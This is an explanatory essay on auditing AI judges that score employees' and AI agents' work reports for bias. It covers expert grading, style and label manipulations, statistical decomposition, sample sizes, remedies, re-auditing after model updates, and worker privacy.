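Good reliability figures don't rule out a skew. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three AI judges rating 120 short requests by learners of English, with a built-in preference for longer requests. The judges' scores barely changed when Kishore repeated the rating, and their combined scores correlated at 0.88 with the human average. Kishore detected the preference by subtracting the human scores from the AI scores. The difference grew by 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words (one standard deviation).

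An employer can use the same kind of test to check whether ratings depend on who did the work. The audit below combines methods from studies of language tests, peer review and business questions. None of these studies audited live performance reviews.

### Sampling and grading the work

The employer starts with a random sample of real reports that the judge has already scored, including unaided, AI-assisted and AI-made work. If agents get mostly routine tasks, differences in difficulty will distort the comparison. To avoid this, the employer can have the agent redo tasks that people have completed, using only the information those people had at the time. Employees who choose to use AI may also be stronger or weaker writers than their colleagues, so volunteers could do some tasks with AI and some without, using a coin toss to decide which.

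Qualified people then grade the reports without knowing who wrote them. This can take a lot of work. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions from their professional experience and graded six AI models' answers. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and each needed about five hours to grade the six answers to one question.

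The experts often disagreed. When two of them graded the same answer, their scores correlated at only 0.29 for general qualities such as reasoning, compared with 0.52 for a checklist of specific requirements. An employer should therefore give its experts a checklist. Each expert should grade both human and AI reports, so that a harsh expert lowers both averages. After grading each report, the experts can also guess whether a human or an AI wrote it. If they gave lower grades to reports they suspected were written by AI, rightly or wrongly, the baseline may be biased.

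Other AI judges can't replace the experts, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the usual formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), the three judges provide as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. If all three share a preference for AI-made work, comparing them with each other won't reveal it. In the statistical model of *CyclicJudge* (2026), a bias that every judge shares becomes part of the panel's average.

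### A high correlation can hide a different scale

Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the six models' answers. The table shows the average quality score from 1 to 5 and the share of checklist requirements met.

| Model | Quality, experts | Quality, AI judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
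| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts, and the correlation between the two sets of quality scores is 0.99. The overall averages also match, at about 3.65. But the judge spread its scores more widely, with a gap of 1.82 points between the best and worst models, compared with 1.10 for the experts. It also gave every model a lower checklist score than the experts did, by up to 10.6 percentage points. An employer that required 50% to pass would pass three models on the experts' grades but only two on the judge's.

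A stretched scale can create a false excess gap, just as bunched scores can. If Fable 5 were the employer's agent and Mistral Large's answers came from its staff, the judge's gap would exceed the experts' by 0.72 points, even if the judge treated equally good answers alike. (The published comparison includes no human answers, so it can't show whether this judge favors AI.)

The employer can check for this by plotting the judge's scores against the experts' grades, with one line for people and one for the agent. Stretching makes both lines steeper, while a bias toward AI puts the agent's line above the people's. Unreliable expert grades can also separate the lines. If the agent's reports are better on average, an agent's report graded 3.5 is more likely than a person's report with the same grade to be a good report that an expert undermarked. Averaging several experts' grades for each report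 reduces this error.

### Crossing source, style and label

Next, the audit shows the judge several versions of each report, so that three things vary independently:

- the source, which is a person, a person using AI or an AI agent
- the style, which is either the original or a rewrite in a common style
- the label, which is missing, true or false

This makes 18 combinations, six for each report. Without the false labels, every report labeled as an agent's would be an agent's work, and the employer couldn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the work.

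A language model rewrites every report in the common style, whether a human or an AI wrote it, following the same instructions on length, headings and tone. The model should come from a different developer than the judge and the agent, so that self-preference doesn't affect the result.

Rewriting can also change a report's substance. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example of a model adding new information to a review it was told only to polish. The experts should therefore grade the rewritten reports as well, and no expert should see both versions of the same report. The employer should discard any rewrite that changed the facts.

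Small accidental changes, such as corrected typos, are harder to avoid. The employer can cancel most of them out by comparing two rewritten versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that this works if the model makes similar accidental changes in both directions and those changes affect the score equally in either style.

Removing the label doesn't guarantee a blind evaluation. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had written its prose. When an AI had written or polished a text based on a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person 99.3% of the time. A judge could therefore recognize human work even after it is rewritten for the audit, although a model asked only for a score may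 not consider who wrote the text. The employer can ask the judge to guess the source in a separate prompt, then check whether its scores correlate with its guesses.

### Position and repeated calls

A judge that compares reports in pairs should see each pair in both orders. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that an AI system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

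The audit should also repeat each call, because a judge can give the same report different scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variation in two small OpenAI models' scores to random differences between runs. Software that stores and reuses answers can hide this variation. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated calls at first returned an exact copy of an earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed because the copies had the same response identifier.

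*MÖVE* (2026) reports that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. In Kishore's simulation, running one prompt on one model five times raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. An employer should still test its own judge and prompt first, because those affect its staff. Testing others shows whether a change would help.

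### Splitting a 0.8-point gap

The audit can now separate the reasons for a gap in ratings. In an example with invented numbers, the employer's software shows the judge each report in its original style with a true label, and the agent averages 0.8 points more than people.

| Version | Judge, people | Judge, agent | Experts, people | Experts, agent | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original style, true label | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
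| Original style, no label | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Common style, no label | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The experts never see a label, so their grades for the original reports are the same in the first two rows.

A mixed-effects model estimates the separate effects from all the versions at once. It is a regression in which some terms are fixed and others vary randomly from one task, report or judge to the next:

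Judge's score − experts' average = base + source + style + (source × style) + label + task + report + judge + random error

The starting point is a person's unlabeled report in the common style. The table omits the separate source, style and label terms that AI-assisted work would have.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The judge's generosity toward a person's report in the common style | +0.1 |
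| Source: agent | The extra points for the agent's work when neither style nor label can explain them | +0.1 |
| Style: original | The change in a person's score when the report keeps its original style, beyond the change in the experts' grades | −0.2 |
| Source × style | The extra reward for the agent's original style compared with a person's | +0.5 |
| Label: "AI agent" | The effect of labeling a report as the agent's, whoever wrote it | −0.1 |
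| Label: "person" | The effect of labeling a report as a person's, whoever wrote it | 0 |
| Task and report | Differences peculiar to one task or report, such as a mistake by its experts | Averages 0 |
| Judge | The generosity of each AI judge, if the audit tests several | Averages 0 |

If the employer uses several judges, the model should also let the source effect vary by judge, since some judges may favor agents more than others do. The employer can drop the judge term if there is only one.

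The 0.8-point gap then has four parts:

- 0.3 points are merit, because the experts also preferred the agent's reports by that much.
- 0.5 points come from the judge's preference for the agent's style beyond what the experts thought it was worth.
- The agent's label takes off 0.1 points.
- The remaining 0.1 points come from something else, perhaps the judge recognizing the agent's work or missing its factual errors.

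The experts' gap shrank from 0.3 to 0.2 when the work was put in the common style, so better writing accounted for 0.1 points of the agent's merit. Hiding the label would make the judge less fair, raising the excess gap from 0.5 to 0.6, so this employer should deal with style first.

The false labels can be used to check the model. If labeling a person's report as an agent's also lowers its score by 0.1 points, the model fits. If it lowers the score by 0.4, the label affects people's and agents' reports differently, and the model needs a label × source interaction term.

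### How many reports the audit needs

The number of reports depends on the smallest excess gap the employer wants to detect:

Reports per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

SD is the standard deviation, across reports, of the difference between the judge's score and the experts' average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size.

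In another invented example, the employer wants to detect a gap of 0.3 points. SD² would be 0.34 if the experts' grades were perfectly reliable, and their disagreements add 0.60 divided by the number of experts grading each report.

| Experts per report | SD | Reports per group | Grades needed for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 164 | 328 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 112 | 448 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 86 | 688 |

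Having one expert grade each of many reports is cheaper than having four experts grade each of a few. A second expert should still grade some of the reports so the employer knows how much the experts disagree. Detecting a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.3 takes nine times as many reports.

If a person and the agent did the same tasks, and the judge's errors on their two reports had a correlation of 0.5, the number of reports needed would fall by half. With one expert grading each report, the employer would need 82 tasks and 164 grades. At the EuroExec pace of 50 minutes per answer, grading would take about 137 hours of expert time, plus the time to grade rewritten versions. Short reports would take less time.

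The result also needs a margin of error. With 112 reports per group and a standard deviation of 0.8, an excess gap of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. The leftover 0.1 points in the worked example could easily be due to chance.

The calculation must count each report once, however many times the evaluator scores it, because ten scores for one report are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues had ten AI judges vote on samples of 100 pairs of answers. When they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, 79% of the samples showed a significant difference, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

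More reports won't settle every comparison. Anand calculated that, on four sets of test questions, a single judge could not reliably separate AI systems less than 0.4 to 1.1 points apart on a five-point scale, even with unlimited questions, because each judge has its own preferences. (The panel behind these figures included a deliberately weak judge.) This limit doesn't apply when an employer audits its only judge, because the employer wants to measure those preferences. It would apply if the employer used that judge's scores alone to claim that its agent was generally better than its staff.

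### Lessons from audits of AI peer review

Audits of AI reviewers have had to solve some of the same problems. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the correspondence audit, the job-application method that Laurito and colleagues also adapted. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten published scientific papers under invented authors' names, paired with two prestigious and two less prestigious American universities. Some copies had no author.

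A researcher can give a language model the same document many times, because a model called afresh each time has no memory of earlier copies. An employer who kept receiving the same resume would become suspicious. Howell and colleagues could therefore compare the model's responses to copies of the same paper, and they collected 402,500 responses. When acting as an editor, the model scored papers from less prestigious universities about 1% lower.

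Even after Howell and colleagues removed the names from the ten papers, the model correctly named who wrote six of them. They then altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do so. An employer should run the same check on any report that circulated publicly.

Howell and colleagues also guarded against false alarms when they compared effects across different groups of authors. Without correction, their 40 tests would have had an 87% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so they used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. One apparent penalty for Black authors at prestigious universities had a p-value of 0.027 before the correction and 0.914 after it. An employer should choose its main comparison before seeing the results and correct any others, such as separate tests for each department.

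The study has limits that an employer can avoid. Its 402,500 responses cover only ten papers, so they are weak evidence of how the model would treat others. The papers were also good enough that the model, acting as a reviewer, rejected them only 6.7% of the time, which left few close decisions for a small bias to change. An employer should include plenty of reports that score near the cutoff for a bonus or promotion. No human reviewers judged the same papers, so the study can't show whether the model is more biased than people.

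*LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a cheaper check on AI reviewers that scored AI-written papers above matched human ones. The researchers took the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead and asked two people to judge each pair. These judges chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. An employer could try this before paying for a full audit, but the pairs with the widest gaps are likely to contain the AI evaluator's worst errors, so they can't show its average bias.

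### Remedies to test again

A remedy can fail or create a new bias, so the employer should repeat the audit after applying one, using reports that it didn't use to design the remedy.

The easiest fix to try is telling the AI judge to ignore style. Yin and colleagues found that a warning about formatting slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges they tested. Having each judge review its first verdict for bias worked better. For Gemma 4 26B, a warning about length lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 75.4%, while a review raised it to 91.6%. The test questions had clear right answers, unlike many workplace reports.

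A prompting strategy that works for one AI judge may not work for another. In Soumik's comparison, the best strategy combined a five-part scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and both orders of presentation. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not statistically significant. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of strategy explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, while differences in how judges responded to it explained 5.6%.

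Using a panel of models dilutes one model's self-preference, but it won't remove a preference for AI-made work that all the models share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than the best single judge. Variety in capability may help more than variety in developers. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority verdicts were still slightly less accurate than those of the three leading models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%).

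Calibration uses the experts' grades to correct the judge. Examples in the prompt made an AI judge of literature reviews rank the authors more as experts did. An employer can also correct the averages afterward, using a method from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

Corrected average = judge's average for all reports − (judge's average − experts' average, for the graded sample)

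In the worked example, this adjustment adds 0.1 points to the people's average and takes 0.4 off the agent's, leaving the 0.3-point gap the experts found. It doesn't correct the errors in individual ratings. If the judge underrated Ana's report by 0.6 points, adding 0.1 still leaves it 0.5 points too low.

People and agents need separate corrections. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For a judge that passes or fails reports, it is:

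True rate = (share passed − share of bad reports passed) / (share of good reports passed − share of bad reports passed)

Suppose 70% of people's reports and 60% of the agent's are good. The judge passes 70% of people's good reports and 20% of their bad ones, but 90% of the agent's good reports and 40% of its bad ones. It therefore passes 55% of people's reports and 70% of the agent's. If the employer measured the judge's error rates only on the agent's work and used them to correct both groups' results, it would estimate that 30% of people's reports and 60% of the agent's were good. The correction would double the agent's false lead from 15 points to 30. Using each group's own error rates gives the right answers, 70% and 60%. Fiedler found a similar failure in a test on biology questions, where using a shared correction gave high confidence that the wrong AI model was better.

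The group-by-group correction in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* is more flexible. Across five sets of human preferences, it reduced errors linked to length by a median of about 60% and errors linked to the judge's own model family by about 46%. Telling the software which answer was longer reduced the length errors by about another third. An employer should likewise tell the software whether a person or an AI did the work. The method protects rare groups less and may not protect groups missing from the graded examples at all, so a sample made up mostly of agents' reports could leave people's ratings uncorrected.

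The employer can also stop rating people and agents on the same scale. It could compare employees with each other and assess the agent by its error rate and cost. Employees would then no longer compete with the agent for bonuses, but the AI evaluator could still favor employees who use AI over those who write unaided, so the employer should keep testing for that bias.

### Monitoring after the model changes

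An audit describes one version of the judge, and vendors can replace the model inside a product without notice. Kishore advises researchers to record the model's version and date of use, and to save its raw output. An employer should do the same and repeat the audit whenever the judge, the agent or the scoring guide changes.

The employer can reuse the same expert-graded reports to test a new judge. The experts' grades stay the same, so their mistakes cancel when the employer compares the new scores with the old. If the change in a report's score has a standard deviation of 0.4, the employer could use 112 reports per group to measure a change in the excess gap to within about 0.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the original audit.

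The employer also needs some new reports each time, because agents change too. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index matched human graders on older models' projects but accepted too many of the newer models' projects. A vendor that has the test reports could tune its judge to do well on them, so the employer should keep some secret.

### Outside auditors and workers' privacy

An outside auditor can test only what the employer and its software vendor allow.

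| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can measure |
|---|---|
| Past scores | The raw gap between people and agents |
| The reports as well | The excess gap, once experts have graded them |
| Permission to submit altered reports to the working judge | The effects of style and labels |
| Version records and notice of updates | Whether the skew has changed |

Past scores alone can mislead an auditor. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that when one judge has scored everything with one prompt, no statistic from those scores can separate the judge's errors from real differences in the work. The auditor should also test the judge through the employer's own software, with the same prompt and settings, because a filename or other detail the software adds can affect the score. An employer would be wise to secure the right to run these tests in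 its contract, because a vendor may otherwise keep its own tests private, as a court allowed Workday to do.

The audit also exposes employees' work to more people and software. Removing their names may not keep them anonymous. Desai and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. The risk is greatest for people who have published a lot. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it labeled as unfamiliar. Rewriting a text with AI gives only partial protection.

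Colleagues may recognize an employee's writing more easily than a model does, so the experts should come from another office or from outside the company. The employer can remove clients' details, use a rewriting model that doesn't keep the text, and keep the list that links reports to employees in a separate place. It should publish results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, and promise not to use the experts' grades to discipline anyone. Without that promise, employees will have good reason to refuse to take part.
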